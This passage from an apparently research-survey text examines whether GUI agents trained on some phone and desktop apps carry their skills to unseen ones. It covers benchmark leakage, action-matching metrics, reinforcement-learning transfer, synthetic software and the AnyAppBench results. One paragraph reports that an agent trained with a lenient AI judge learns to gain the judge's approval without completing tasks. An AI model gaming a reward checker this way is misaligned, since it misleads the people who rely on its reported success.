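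That number is about 11,000 times larger than the largest training set tested, so it is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes independent steps and no recovery from mistakes, and it comes from one fairly small model that took element trees as input, not screenshots. The estimate is a reason to doubt that imitation alone would be enough. It does not show that agents cannot learn to use new apps, because a stronger starting model or practice by trial and error could change the curve.

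The scores for unseen apps (58.5%), unseen tasks (59.6%) and unseen categories (57.4%) are very close. But the test sets overlap, since a task in an unseen category also counts as an unseen task in an unseen app, so the scores don't show that the three kinds of novelty are equally hard. The three sets list 2,134 demonstrations between them, but based on the dataset's totals, at most about 820 of these can be different.

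### Leaks and other weaknesses of the label

A test task can also have a near-copy in the training data. *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur et al., 2024) compared Mind2Web's training set with its test of new tasks on familiar websites. The training set includes "add Prometheus movie to watchlist", and the test set includes "add The Wire to the watchlist". Both sets also have a task to find the cheapest flight between two cities on a given date. These test tasks are new instances of known templates, although the test was meant to measure success on new tasks.

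Verma and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The watchlist tasks share three words ("add", "to" and "watchlist") out of seven, so their similarity is about 0.43. The researchers pooled the tasks for each website and moved those least like any other into a new test set. This removes the near-copies but also fills the test set with the most unusual tasks.

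Careless use of the data also causes leaks. UK Government BEIS's *Mind2Web*, a ready-made package for running the benchmark, uses the training set by default because it is meant to test the choice of actions. A high score would therefore mean little for a model trained on that data. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, leaves the test set out of the main download to prevent leakage. Gu and colleagues criticise some later work on phone agents for training and testing on the same tasks, or for generating new training tasks without checking whether they overlapped with the test.

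Even if the division is clean, the underlying model may have been trained on material about an "unseen" app. General models learn from huge collections of web pages, which can include help articles, screenshots and the websites themselves. Verma and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o that had no training on Mind2Web. It completed 15.4% of tasks on the familiar websites, 15.9% on the new ones and 19.9% in the new domains. The labels "familiar" and "new" don't apply to such an agent, because no test set is known to be closer to its training than the others.

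The AndroidControl results are similarly hard to interpret. Given only the goal, and without any training on the dataset, GPT-4 got 45.6% of steps right in Google's apps and 28.7% in other companies' apps. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to better-labelled element trees in Google's apps, but earlier exposure to those apps could have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Researchers who start from a model already trained on GUIs, as Gu and colleagues do, can call an app unseen only relative to the training they add.

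Shared design conventions make "unseen" a weaker label, although they are not leaks. Many apps use the same magnifying glass for search and the same three lines for a menu, and many shops put "Add to cart" beside the price. Using these conventions in a new app is a useful skill, and most apps require little else. Success on those apps is weaker evidence that an agent can use one that breaks the conventions, such as specialised factory software. The most convincing tests use private software, or apps released after the model's training data ends.

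### Matching actions and finishing tasks

For all three datasets, researchers compared an agent's actions with recorded ones. This takes few resources and is exactly repeatable, but it can make an agent look better or worse than a success rate would.

Accuracy on single steps doesn't reflect the consequences of mistakes. At each step in Mind2Web, the agent receives the screen and earlier actions from a human demonstration, even if it got the previous step wrong, so it never has to find its way back from the wrong page. On familiar websites, the best agent got 52.0% of steps right but got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. The share of fully correct tasks was 5.1% on new websites and 2.9% in new domains. AndroidControl shows the same effect. The trained model got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks, although its accuracy per step was about the same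 for both.

A score for whole tasks can be too low when it depends on the agent matching a recording of a person. Suppose the task is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM, and the phone already has one, switched off. The agent could switch it on, while the person in the recording created a new one. Both reach the goal, but the agent's action does not match. Mind2Web consists of saved pages, so if the agent clicks something the person did not, there may be no next page to show, and the task counts as failed.

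Scores also depend on the rules for matching an agent's actions to the recorded ones. *Android in the Wild* counts a tap as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded tap, which is loose enough to accept some neighbouring buttons. But it counts pressing the phone's back button instead of the app's back arrow as a mistake, while AndroidControl treats the two as the same action. Rawles, Li and colleagues also had people judge about 87 attempts per test in Google's apps. The share of matching actions tended to rise and fall with the true success rate, while the share of tasks in which every action matched was lower than the true rate.

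### What live tests changed

Live tests such as AndroidWorld avoid these problems. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on AndroidControl's demonstrations and ran it on 80 of AndroidWorld's tasks. Almost none of the apps in those tasks appear in AndroidControl. The model completed 22.1% of the tasks, while M3A with GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, completed 36.3%.

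AndroidWorld also differs from AndroidControl in its goals and the actions it requires. People wrote AndroidControl's goals in a wordy style, while AndroidWorld's are short commands. Long presses make up 0.2% of the actions in AndroidControl's training data, but agents often need them in AndroidWorld, for example to clear a text field. The 22.1% therefore reflects several kinds of novelty at once, as often happens in a real change of software, and can't be attributed to unfamiliar apps alone.

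Live apps also let agents learn from their own attempts. After reinforcement learning in AndroidWorld, the same model completed 51.3% of the tasks. The apps were no longer unseen by then, so the improvement shows the value of practice in an app, not transfer to others. Measuring transfer requires keeping some apps out of the practice as well, so Gu and colleagues divided AndroidWorld's apps into a training group and a test group.

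## Training on a few apps and testing on others

Gu and colleagues' benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, separates training tasks from test tasks. They train an agent on the training tasks by reinforcement learning and measure how much it improves on the test tasks. They run this experiment three times, testing once on new task instances, once on new templates and once on tasks in new apps.

### Three ways to divide one benchmark

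Of AndroidWorld's 116 templates, 38 produce the same task whatever random values the program uses, so they cannot supply separate instances for training and testing. Gu and colleagues dropped them. The other 78 templates cover 17 apps, and the researchers divided them in three ways:

| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,149 instances of 78 templates in 17 apps | 234 other instances of the same templates |
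| Templates | 836 instances of 57 templates in 14 apps | 54 instances of 18 other templates in the same apps |
| Apps | 905 instances of 62 templates in 12 apps | 48 instances of 16 templates in 5 other apps |

The five apps held back for the new-app test are Clock, Audio Recorder, OsmAnd (maps), Tasks (a to-do list) and Broccoli (recipes).

Each test template appears with three different fillings. AndroidWorld's templates have difficulty ratings from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard), and the researchers chose the six sets so that each averages about 1.7.

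### Learning from eight attempts

The starting model is UI-TARS-7B-SFT, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it on a large collection of GUI demonstrations, and it completes 23.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks. At each step it receives the current screenshot and its earlier screenshots, thoughts and actions.

The agent practises with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. It attempts each task eight times, with at most 20 actions per attempt, and AndroidWorld's checker gives each attempt a reward *R* of 1 or 0. The model picks its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

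A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt, which is why Gu and colleagues call it a trajectory-level advantage (a trajectory is the full record of one attempt). Training then minimises

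L = −(1/N) Σ min( r·A, clip(r)·A )

The sum runs over all *N* actions in the eight attempts. The ratio *r* is the probability the model now gives an action, divided by the probability it gave that action during the attempt. Clipping keeps this ratio close to 1, so that a few attempts cannot change the model too much. Training makes actions from successful attempts more probable and actions from failed attempts less probable.

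If an agent takes nine good actions and one bad one, and fails, this method makes all ten less likely. Over many attempts this largely evens out, because the good actions also occur in successes. A more serious limit is that the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail, because their rewards all equal the mean and their advantage is zero. So an agent can only improve at tasks it already completes sometimes. Papoudakis and colleagues found a similar limit with a different algorithm. Their agent kept failing tasks that needed the phone's clipboard, which it had never used.

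Each training step covers two tasks, so 500 steps cover 1,000 tasks and 8,000 attempts. If the program draws tasks evenly, an agent training for the new-app test practises each of its 905 instances about once and each of its 62 templates about 16 times. It therefore has many chances to learn how those 12 apps work, but little chance to memorise particular instances.

### What 500 steps of practice achieved

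These are the gains in test success, in percentage points, after 500 steps. Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm:

| What is new in the test | Gain with GRPO | Gain with PPO | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 21.8 | 17.1 | 234 |
| Templates | 15.7 | 15.7 | 54 |
| Apps | 8.3 | 8.3 | 48 |

The best-known number from the work is a larger gain of 26.1 points, from 23.0% to 49.1%. It comes from a longer run of 2,000 steps, in which the agent began with easy tasks, then added medium ones, and finally practised all of them. The researchers scored this run on all 116 templates, including the 38 they had excluded from training. Their abstract lists 26.1 next to 15.7 and 8.3, which makes the contrast look greater than it is, because the comparable figure for new instances is 21.8.

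In all three experiments, success on the practice tasks kept rising during training. Test success on new instances rose too, but on new templates and new apps it levelled off early, so more of the same practice would probably not have closed the gap between practice and test success. The researchers tested saved copies of the model only after training had finished, so they could not have used the test results to guide training.

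A likely explanation for the curves is that early practice teaches habits that are useful in any app, such as checking a form before saving it, while later practice mostly teaches where things are in the training apps. Both kinds of learning earn the same reward.

### How much weight four tasks can bear

The new-app test has only 48 tasks, so a gain of 8.3 points means solving four more tasks. If an agent's true success rate were 30%, its score on 48 independent tasks would have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. But the tasks aren't independent, because they come from 16 templates, each filled in three ways. An agent that learns to solve all three versions of one more template gains 6.3 points. Half of the tasks are in one app, Broccoli, while Clock and Audio Recorder have three each.

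The true gain in new apps could therefore be close to zero or well above 8 points. PPO's identical result gives some support for the gain, but it comes from the same 48 tasks and the same starting model. The gain on new instances is much more certain, at 51 tasks out of 234. Practice therefore seems to help more with new instances than with new apps. The exact ratio between the gains is not worth quoting, especially because each test uses different tasks and the training sets differ in size.

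UI-TARS's earlier training may also have included some of the five apps, and Clock is particularly likely to have been one of them. This could bias the result in either direction. Earlier training on an app leaves the agent less to learn, but general practice might also help it use what it learned before.

One way around this problem is to invent the app. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated a tree of artificial screens joined by icons. The icons were unusual and had random names, so that no model could know in advance what they did. A typical task was to get from page 0 to page 6. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from two branches of the tree, then by reinforcement learning on two more, and tested it on the fifth. The demonstrations included every single-click link in the test branch, so only the multi-click routes were new to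 the model.

After training on the demonstrations, the model scored 98.9% at choosing the next click on prepared routes in familiar parts of the app and 55.5% on those in the test branch. Reinforcement learning raised the test-branch score to about 63%. When the model had to find its own route, its success rate rose only from 14.3% to 17.5%. In this artificial app, too, practice elsewhere helped a little, but most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar parts remained.

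### Which skills carried over

Gu and colleagues looked for new templates that the agent failed before practice and completed afterwards, and then for practised templates that could have taught it the necessary skill. They describe five pairs:

| Practised task | New task it then completed | Shared skill |
|---|---|---|
| Delete recipes that use an ingredient | Delete three named recipes | Using search to shorten the list |
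| Save a favourite place at given coordinates | Add a map marker at given coordinates | Finding a point by its coordinates |
| Find the first event after 4 pm on Sunday | Find what is planned for Friday at 10 am | Going to the right date in a calendar |
| Find the number of people at a meeting in a note | Find out whether a note is marked as a to-do | Looking up facts in notes |
| Fill in a new contact | Enter a new expense | Putting each detail in the right field |

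These are skills a person would also reuse, and the last pair spans two apps. But all five come from the new-template experiment, in which the agent had trained on other tasks in the same apps. They show how skills transfer among familiar apps, but provide little evidence about the five apps held back for the new-app test. The researchers also inferred the links by inspection. A stronger test would be to remove the recipe-search template from training and see whether the agent still learned to delete recipes by name.

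### A little practice in the new app

Because practice in other apps helped so little, Gu and colleagues gave the agent a small amount of practice in the five test apps. They took the model that had practised for 500 steps in the other 12 apps, created eight task instances for each test app, and trained for 50 more steps. They tried this both with a single model practising on all 40 instances and with five separate models, each practising in one app.

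The shared model gained 6.3 points over the model without extra practice, and the separate models gained 10.4. With 48 test tasks, those gains amount to three and five tasks, so the separate models solved only two more tasks than the shared model. Their advantage may also come from more practice. If every model trained for 50 steps at two tasks per step, each separate model practised each of its instances about 12 times, and the shared model only two or three times.

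The practice instances also come from the same 16 templates as the test. For Clock, the agent practised on eight instances of one template and was then tested on three more instances of it. After this practice, the test measures success on new instances in a known app, where earlier results had already shown that practice works well. It does not show whether the agent could do a different kind of task in the same app.

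Practice of this kind needs a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded, and nobody may have written one for an unfamiliar app. A large model could judge the attempts instead, and Gu and colleagues tried this on easy tasks in familiar apps. With AndroidWorld's own checker, 400 steps of practice raised success by 26.2 points, compared with 11.5 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Gemini marked many failed attempts as successful, and its estimate of the training success rate was 10 points too high at first and 20 points too high later. A newer judge would probably make fewer mistakes, but an agent that practises with a lenient judge learns to get the judge's approval whether or not it completes the task.

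### Practice pays mostly where it happens

In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report results that also fit this pattern. They used reinforcement learning to train two agents on tasks from AndroidWorld and from AndroidLab, a second benchmark of phone tasks. The agents' success rates rose by 15.2 and 14.0 points on AndroidWorld, and by 3.8 and 8.6 points on AndroidLab. On AndroidControl, whose tasks were left out of this training, the share of correct steps fell slightly when the agents were given only the overall goal, from 72.8% to 71.3% for one and from 77.5% to 73.9% for the other.

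The fall doesn't prove that the agents became worse in other apps, because an agent loses points on AndroidControl if it takes a different route from the recorded one. The agents had also seen AndroidControl demonstrations earlier in training, so its apps were not new to them. Still, there is no sign that improving by 14 or 15 points in one set of apps helped the agents in another.

### More apps for the same number of demonstrations

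Gu and colleagues name the small number of apps as a limitation of their work. Twelve apps may be too few for an agent to learn what apps have in common. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *OpenMobile-2*, using demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning.

They fixed the training set at 2,000 demonstrations from an emulated phone and changed only the number of apps that these came from. The smallest version used 15 apps. The others kept those 15 and replaced some of their demonstrations with ones from additional apps, up to 53 apps in all. The researchers then tested each agent on AndroidWorld tasks in the 15 familiar apps and in apps that none of the versions had used:

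| | 15 training apps | 53 training apps |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the 15 familiar apps | 2,000 (133 per app) | about 780 (52 per app) |
| Demonstrations in the 38 added apps | none | about 1,220 (32 per app) |
| Success in familiar apps | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Success in unseen apps | 60.7% | 67.5% |

Training on more apps raised success in unseen apps by 6.8 points without any extra data. The 15 familiar apps had over 60% fewer demonstrations, but success in them fell by only 2.3 points. The gap in success between familiar and unseen apps shrank from 13.0 points to 3.9. The two groups of tasks may not be equally hard, so the size of each gap means little by itself, but the tasks stayed the same while the gap shrank.

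This is the cleanest evidence on breadth so far, because the amount of data stayed the same, but the test is probably small. AndroidWorld has only 116 task templates, and the researchers do not report how many are for unseen apps. If 40 were, a gain of 6.8 points would be fewer than three tasks per run. In the project's main results, which cover all 116 tasks, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 to 4.1 points, and scores on a smaller set would vary more.

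The added apps may also resemble the test apps. The collection from which Yan, Zhang and colleagues drew includes four file managers besides the standard Files app, a second calendar and another notes app. An agent that has used several file managers should find the next one easier, but this is transfer within a known category, and it may not extend to software with no similar app in the training set. The researchers checked their full training set for tasks worded like the benchmark's. About 1% of its emulator instructions were fairly similar in meaning to an AndroidWorld task, and none was identical. This check did not measure how closely the apps resemble each other.

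The full training set is much larger, with 11,643 demonstrations in more than 110 apps, including 35 working copies of commercial apps such as the shopping app Taobao. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on these demonstrations, and then by reinforcement learning, rose from 67.1% to 79.9% on AndroidWorld. This gain doesn't measure transfer, because the training set includes AndroidWorld's apps. The same model's rise from 31.9% to 59.6% on hard tasks on real phones is more encouraging, because the training used only emulated phones and simulated apps.

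The reinforcement-learning stage, which used 512 tasks in simulated apps, contributed little to these gains. It raised the smaller 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 35.9% to 38.3% on a benchmark of similar simulated apps and from 73.3% to 74.0% on AndroidWorld, but did not change it on real phones. Yan, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how closely the practice apps match the test, which agrees with Gu's result.

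### Invented software as training material

Real apps are slow to prepare for training because somebody has to install each one, fill it with data and find a way to reset it. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents write 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, such as photo editors, mail programs and spreadsheets. Other agents operated each program with mouse and keyboard and reported faults, which the coding agents repaired. In a sample of 20, a program took about four hours and cost about $71, so the whole library would cost roughly $13,000.

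Jin and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from these programs and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks in eight real programs, none of which it had used in this training. For comparison, they trained the same model on demonstrations from OSWorld's own programs, and on both sets together. They also tested all versions on 120 tasks in twelve of the invented programs. The scores are the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts, so they are higher than an ordinary success rate would be:

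| Source of the demonstrations | Score on OSWorld | Score on invented programs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's programs | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Invented programs | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.5% |

Training on demonstrations from the invented programs raised OSWorld scores by 15.6 points, about three-quarters of the 20.1 points gained from demonstrations in OSWorld's own eight programs. In the opposite direction, demonstrations from OSWorld's programs raised scores on the invented programs by 7.5 points, about half of the 14.2 points gained from the invented programs' own demonstrations. Training on many varied programs therefore carried over better than training on a few, as one would expect if breadth matters. However, Jin and colleagues do not say in their main results whether the two sets contained the same number of demonstrations, so a difference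 in number may explain part of the gap.

Transfer also varied greatly between programs. The model trained on invented software did better than the one trained on OSWorld's programs in the Chrome browser (58.7% against 54.4%) and the code editor VS Code (60.9% against 52.2%). In the spreadsheet program Calc, it scored only 31.9%, against 44.7% for the model trained on OSWorld's programs and 27.7% for the starting model. It had a similar shortfall in the presentation program Impress. Spreadsheet and presentation programs have many specialised functions in deep menus, and knowing how software usually works is probably not enough to find them.

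The coding agents tended to produce similar layouts, so Jin and colleagues required any two versions of a program to differ in at least two aspects of layout. This raised the average on a measure of structural difference from 4.9 to 83.6. But they did not train an agent on the more uniform programs, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from variety in layout and how much from the number of programs.

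### Breadth against volume

Most studies increase the number of apps and the amount of training data together. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) prepared 200 real programs, from medical imaging to accounting, and trained a small 2-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 successful runs by a stronger one. They report that the small model's performance rose with the number of programs and tasks in training, and carried over to programs outside the training set. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) also describes agents that improved steadily as the number of generated practice environments rose from 240 to 480 and then 969, but its test environments came from the same generator, which makes the test easier than a real unfamiliar app. We can't tell from either study whether an agent trained on the same amount of data from fewer programs would have done as well.

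*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) offers a useful way to separate the two. It concerns agents that send commands to other programs and do not use a GUI, but the same arithmetic applies. The number of training tasks is

N = A × T × S

where *A* is the number of apps, *T* the number of tasks per app, and *S* the number of different sets of starting data per task. Gu's 905 training instances for the new-app test are 12 apps with about 5 templates each and about 15 fillings per template. Almost all the volume comes from the fillings, because a program can generate them for nothing. New templates need a checker, and new apps need a good deal of preparation, so a training set tends to grow fastest in the direction that teaches an agent least about other apps.

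In the AndroidControl experiment described earlier, more demonstrations widened the gap between familiar and unseen apps, while in *OpenMobile-2*, more apps with the same number of demonstrations narrowed it. The sizes of these effects aren't comparable because the two studies use different models and measures. If an agent will meet unfamiliar apps, the next hundred demonstrations will probably help more if they come from new apps than from apps already in the training data. If the agent will only use a few known apps, more training in those apps is still the better choice.

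Training on many apps does not by itself make an agent general. The model that Papoudakis and colleagues trained on AndroidControl had demonstrations from far more apps than any in *OpenMobile-2*, yet it completed fewer than a quarter of their AndroidWorld tasks. Most of its successes were easy tasks close to its training data, such as switching Bluetooth on or off. It started from a general language model and had no access to screenshots, whereas the 9-billion-parameter model in *OpenMobile-2* could complete 54.3% of AndroidWorld's tasks before that paper's training began. Some of the apparent effect of training on 53 apps may therefore depend on starting with a model that had already learned a great deal about software.

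None of these studies varies the number of apps while keeping the amount of reinforcement learning fixed. Gu and colleagues' agent practised in 12 apps, and *OpenMobile-2* varied the number of apps only for demonstrations. Three training runs of 8,000 attempts each, in 12, 50 and 180 apps, would show whether performance in new apps levels off early because of reinforcement learning itself or because the agent has only 12 apps to practise in. Invented programs cost about $71 each, so the supply of apps would no longer be the main obstacle to this experiment.

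## The same task in a different app

Gu and colleagues tested their agent on new apps with new goals, so either change could explain a lower score. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal fixed and changes only the app. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, uses the same kind of emulated phone as AndroidWorld.

### Matching 100 goals to 52 apps

AnyAppBench covers ten categories of app: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks. Each category has ten task templates. Of these 100 templates, 48 keep the goal of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new, such as forwarding a message or adding a world clock. Of the 52 apps, 11 come from AndroidWorld (the "original" apps) and 41 are new. Every app has to support all ten templates in its category, which gives 520 task-app pairs.

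One task is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM. The instruction, the starting state and the condition for success are the same in all six clock apps, and the task succeeds if an alarm for that time is active at the end. Only the check differs, because two of the apps store their alarms where a program can read them, while for the other four the checker reads the screen.

Tran and colleagues chose the apps for variety. They compared candidates on six properties, including menu depth and how standard the controls were, and dropped near-duplicates. They settled the list before testing any agent, so they could not have picked apps because agents failed in them.

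The researchers kept a pair only if the app supported the same goal, a program could check the same result, the whole test ran from start to finish, and a person could complete the task using only the agent's six actions (tap, long-press, swipe, type, press a key and wait). The last condition rules out impossible tasks, but the researchers did not measure how often people failed or how long they took, so a task may be harder in some apps than in others.

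### The gap between original and new apps

Tran and colleagues tested 13 agents, with three runs per pair:

- five models trained to operate GUIs (UI-Venus-Navi-72B, UI-Venus-7B, GUI-Owl-7B, MAI-UI-8B and UI Voyager-4B)
- three general open models from the Qwen family
- two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1
- Mobile-Agent-v3, which adds planning and memory to an existing model
- two hybrids, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1 plans each action and a separate model finds the target on the screen

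They first work out an agent's success rate in each app and then average over apps, so that every app counts equally. The gap is

Δ = (average over the new apps) − (average over the original apps)

and a negative Δ means that the agent did worse in the new apps. The second measure, σ, is the standard deviation of the agent's success rates across the new apps.

Without the hybrids, the agents completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, so Δ is −11.4 points (95% confidence interval −14.1 to −9.1). With the hybrids, the averages are 43.6% and 31.4%. All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, both on the tasks from AndroidWorld, where the average loss was 13.3 points, and on the tasks Tran and colleagues added, where it was 13.8. AndroidWorld designed its tasks around particular apps, which might have made them awkward in others, but Tran and colleagues wrote theirs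 for a whole category of apps and found a similar loss.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because Tran and colleagues are inconsistent about which clock app is the original. Their list of apps gives AndroidWorld's app as "Clock" and counts Google Clock as new, but their sub-goal results mark Google Clock as the original. The 13 agents completed about 83% of tasks in Google Clock and 42% in Clock. Averaging the published results for each app puts the agents about 15 points lower in new apps if Google Clock is the original, and about 10 points lower if Clock is.

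### Strong agents and weak agents

Strong agents lost the most points, partly because they had more to lose. An agent that starts at 20% cannot drop by 29 points, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The share of its original success that an agent loses is a fairer comparison. These are the results on the tasks from AndroidWorld:

| Agent | Original apps | New apps | Points lost | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
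| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 29.0 | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 18.6 | 31% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 25.3 | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9% | 34.5% | 14.4 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 3.0 | 14% |

Gemini lost almost ten times as many points as Qwen3-VL-8B, but its loss as a share of success was about two and a half times as large. On the added tasks, Gemini lost 25% of its success and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 27%. So the results do not show that stronger agents generalise worse. Gemini was still far ahead of the weaker agents in the new apps.

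UI Voyager-4B is the clearest case of an agent that depends on familiar material. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks but only 23.2% of the added ones. Qwen3-VL-8B did about equally well on both (20.7% and 21.4%), so the added tasks are not obviously harder. Tran and colleagues note that developers tuned several of the agents on AndroidWorld, which would explain skill that is limited to particular tasks in particular apps.

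### How much depends on the app

For most agents, σ was between 20 and 37 points, which is larger than the average gap. Part of this spread comes from the categories, since the agents did far better in messaging apps than in music players. But the differences within a category are also large. The table gives the average of all 13 agents over the ten tasks in each app:

| Category | Original app | New apps |
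|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Simple SMS Messenger 74% | Messages 71%, Fossify Messages 65%, QUIK SMS 59% |
| Contacts | Google Contacts 70% | Simple Contacts Pro SE 49%, Fossify Contacts 33%, Right Contact 27%, Connect You 14% |
| Files | Material Files 48% | Fossify File Manager 57%, Amaze 54%, X-plore 35%, Total Commander 32% |
| Maps | OsmAnd 33% | Organic Maps 38%, CoMaps 34% |

An agent that can add a contact in Google Contacts may be nearly useless in Connect You. But the agents did slightly better in both new maps apps than in the original, and they also beat their original score in two of the new file managers. An average gap of 11 or 12 points is therefore a poor predictor of results in any one app.

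An agent's success can vary with what is on the screen even when the app stays the same. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) gave six agents the same tasks on phones filled with the data of different invented users. Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on the user. Gaps of a few points between two apps may therefore come from their contents as much as their design.

### A list of steps does not close the gap

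The gap may arise because agents don't know how to break an unfamiliar task into steps. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task, which they put at the start of the agent's instructions. For the alarm task, the sub-goals might be to open the list of alarms, create a new one, set it to 6:00 PM and save it. Gemini received the task instruction but not the app, so its sub-goals were the same for every clock app and could not include the name or position of any button.

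The test covered five of the smaller agents, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and compared 5,165 pairs of runs with and without the list. The results differed between two groups of categories:

| Categories | Without the list | With the list | Runs gained | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks | 37.8% | 40.9% | 265 | 193 |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars | 18.3% | 14.8% | 137 | 238 |

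Across all ten categories, 402 runs failed without the list and succeeded with it, while 431 did the opposite, so the list's overall effect was close to zero.

In the first group, the list helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points), so the gap grew from 14.9 points to 18.8. This growth could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −4.4 to +13.1). In the second group, the gap shrank only because the list did more harm in the original apps (6.3 points) than in the new ones (2.8 points).

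The effect also varied by agent and by app. UI-Venus-7B gained 9.6 points in the first group, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 10.7 in the second. Success rose by 22 points in Google Contacts and fell by 15 in Simple Contacts Pro SE, although both apps received the same lists.

A general list can mislead an agent if the app needs a different procedure. Tran and colleagues did not establish that this caused the losses, but *GUIDE* (2026), which gives agents advice drawn from tutorial videos, shows how it can happen. In one failed run, the agent was asked to convert a photograph to another format, but the video explained how to install darktable, a plug-in for processing raw camera files. The agent spent 13 steps trying to install software and never converted the photograph.

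### Why the failed runs failed

Tran and colleagues also sorted failed runs by cause. They used six labels:

- **planning:** the agent chose a wrong step, left one out or stopped too early
- **grounding:** the plan was reasonable but the agent acted on the wrong element
- **mixed:** both kinds of error mattered
- **execution or tooling:** the software around the model failed, for example because it could not read the model's command
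- **environment or evaluator:** the app, the phone or possibly the checker was at fault
- **unknown**

Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen model each labelled all 4,529 failed runs in the first group of categories. People labelled 559 failed runs from all ten categories as a reference. Gemini gave the same label as the person in 45.1% of cases. Agreement rose to 75.3% when the researchers merged the planning, grounding and mixed labels into one class and all other labels into another.

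The second figure looks respectable until one counts the human labels. People put 396 of the 559 runs (70.8%) in the planning-or-grounding class, so a judge that always gave that answer would have agreed with them almost as often as Gemini did. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini's κ with people was low, at 0.28 on six classes and 0.35 on two. In the first group of categories, where Gemini's labels support the published conclusions, κ on two classes was only 0.14. Gemini agreed with people in 74.3% of cases there, while always answering "planning or grounding" would have agreed in 84.1%.

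The two automatic judges also gave the same label in only 25.9% of cases. Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed most to grounding or tooling. The human labels are not a firm standard either, because only one person labelled each run.

Tran and colleagues report that the causes of failure shift with the app. Gemini attributed 79.5% of failures in the original apps to planning and grounding, and 75.2% in the new ones. That difference is too small to trust, because Gemini disagrees with people in a quarter of cases. The labels don't show whether agents in new apps mostly plan badly or mostly miss their targets.

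### No plan, no target or no knowledge of the app

The gap may arise because an agent lacks a plan, cannot find the controls, or does not know the app's workflow. The other results help a little more in choosing between these explanations.

The sub-goal experiment is weak evidence against the first explanation. Agents that only lacked a plan should have gained more from being given one, but some of the sub-goal lists may have been incomplete or wrong, and the experiment included no large model.

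The hybrids help test the second explanation because they include a separate model that only finds targets. On the AndroidWorld tasks, adding this model raised success in new apps from 52.1% to 61.0% for Gemini and from 41.8% to 50.6% for GPT-5.1. On the added tasks, Gemini fell from 58.9% to 54.7% and GPT-5.1 barely changed. Finding controls seems to be part of the problem, but the hybrids still lost between 12.8 and 27.3 points in new apps.

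Grounding made a large difference in Chrono, a clock app. Gemini and GPT-5.1 each failed all 30 attempts on their own. With the separate grounding model, Gemini succeeded in 28 and GPT-5.1 in 23, so their planning was evidently good enough. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a much weaker model, completed 18 of its 30 attempts without any help, so the two stronger models' zero scores may be due to a technical fault, such as taps landing in the wrong place, rather than an unfamiliar design.

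The remaining explanation is that the agent lacks knowledge of the workflow, which neither a general list of steps nor a better grounding model can supply. GPT-5.1's attempts to create a contact for "Jack White" and mark it as a favourite fit this explanation. It finished the task in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it entered the name and number and did not finish saving the contact and marking it as a favourite. Overlooking a button could cause the same failure, so a single run is not enough to identify the cause.

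*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of interfaces separately from their ability to find things on screen. Its 3,483 questions used screenshots from 292 apps, with the relevant element already marked. Models usually knew what a single control was for, but they were worse at recognising the current state of the software, predicting the effect of an action and judging whether a task was complete. This is consistent with the idea that agents can read an unfamiliar screen without knowing how the app behaves. But the study did not compare familiar apps with unfamiliar ones, so its results don't show that this lack of knowledge causes the gap.

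The workflow explanation therefore survives mostly because the other two do poorly. Giving agents correct steps for each particular app would test it directly.

### Unfamiliar apps or harder apps

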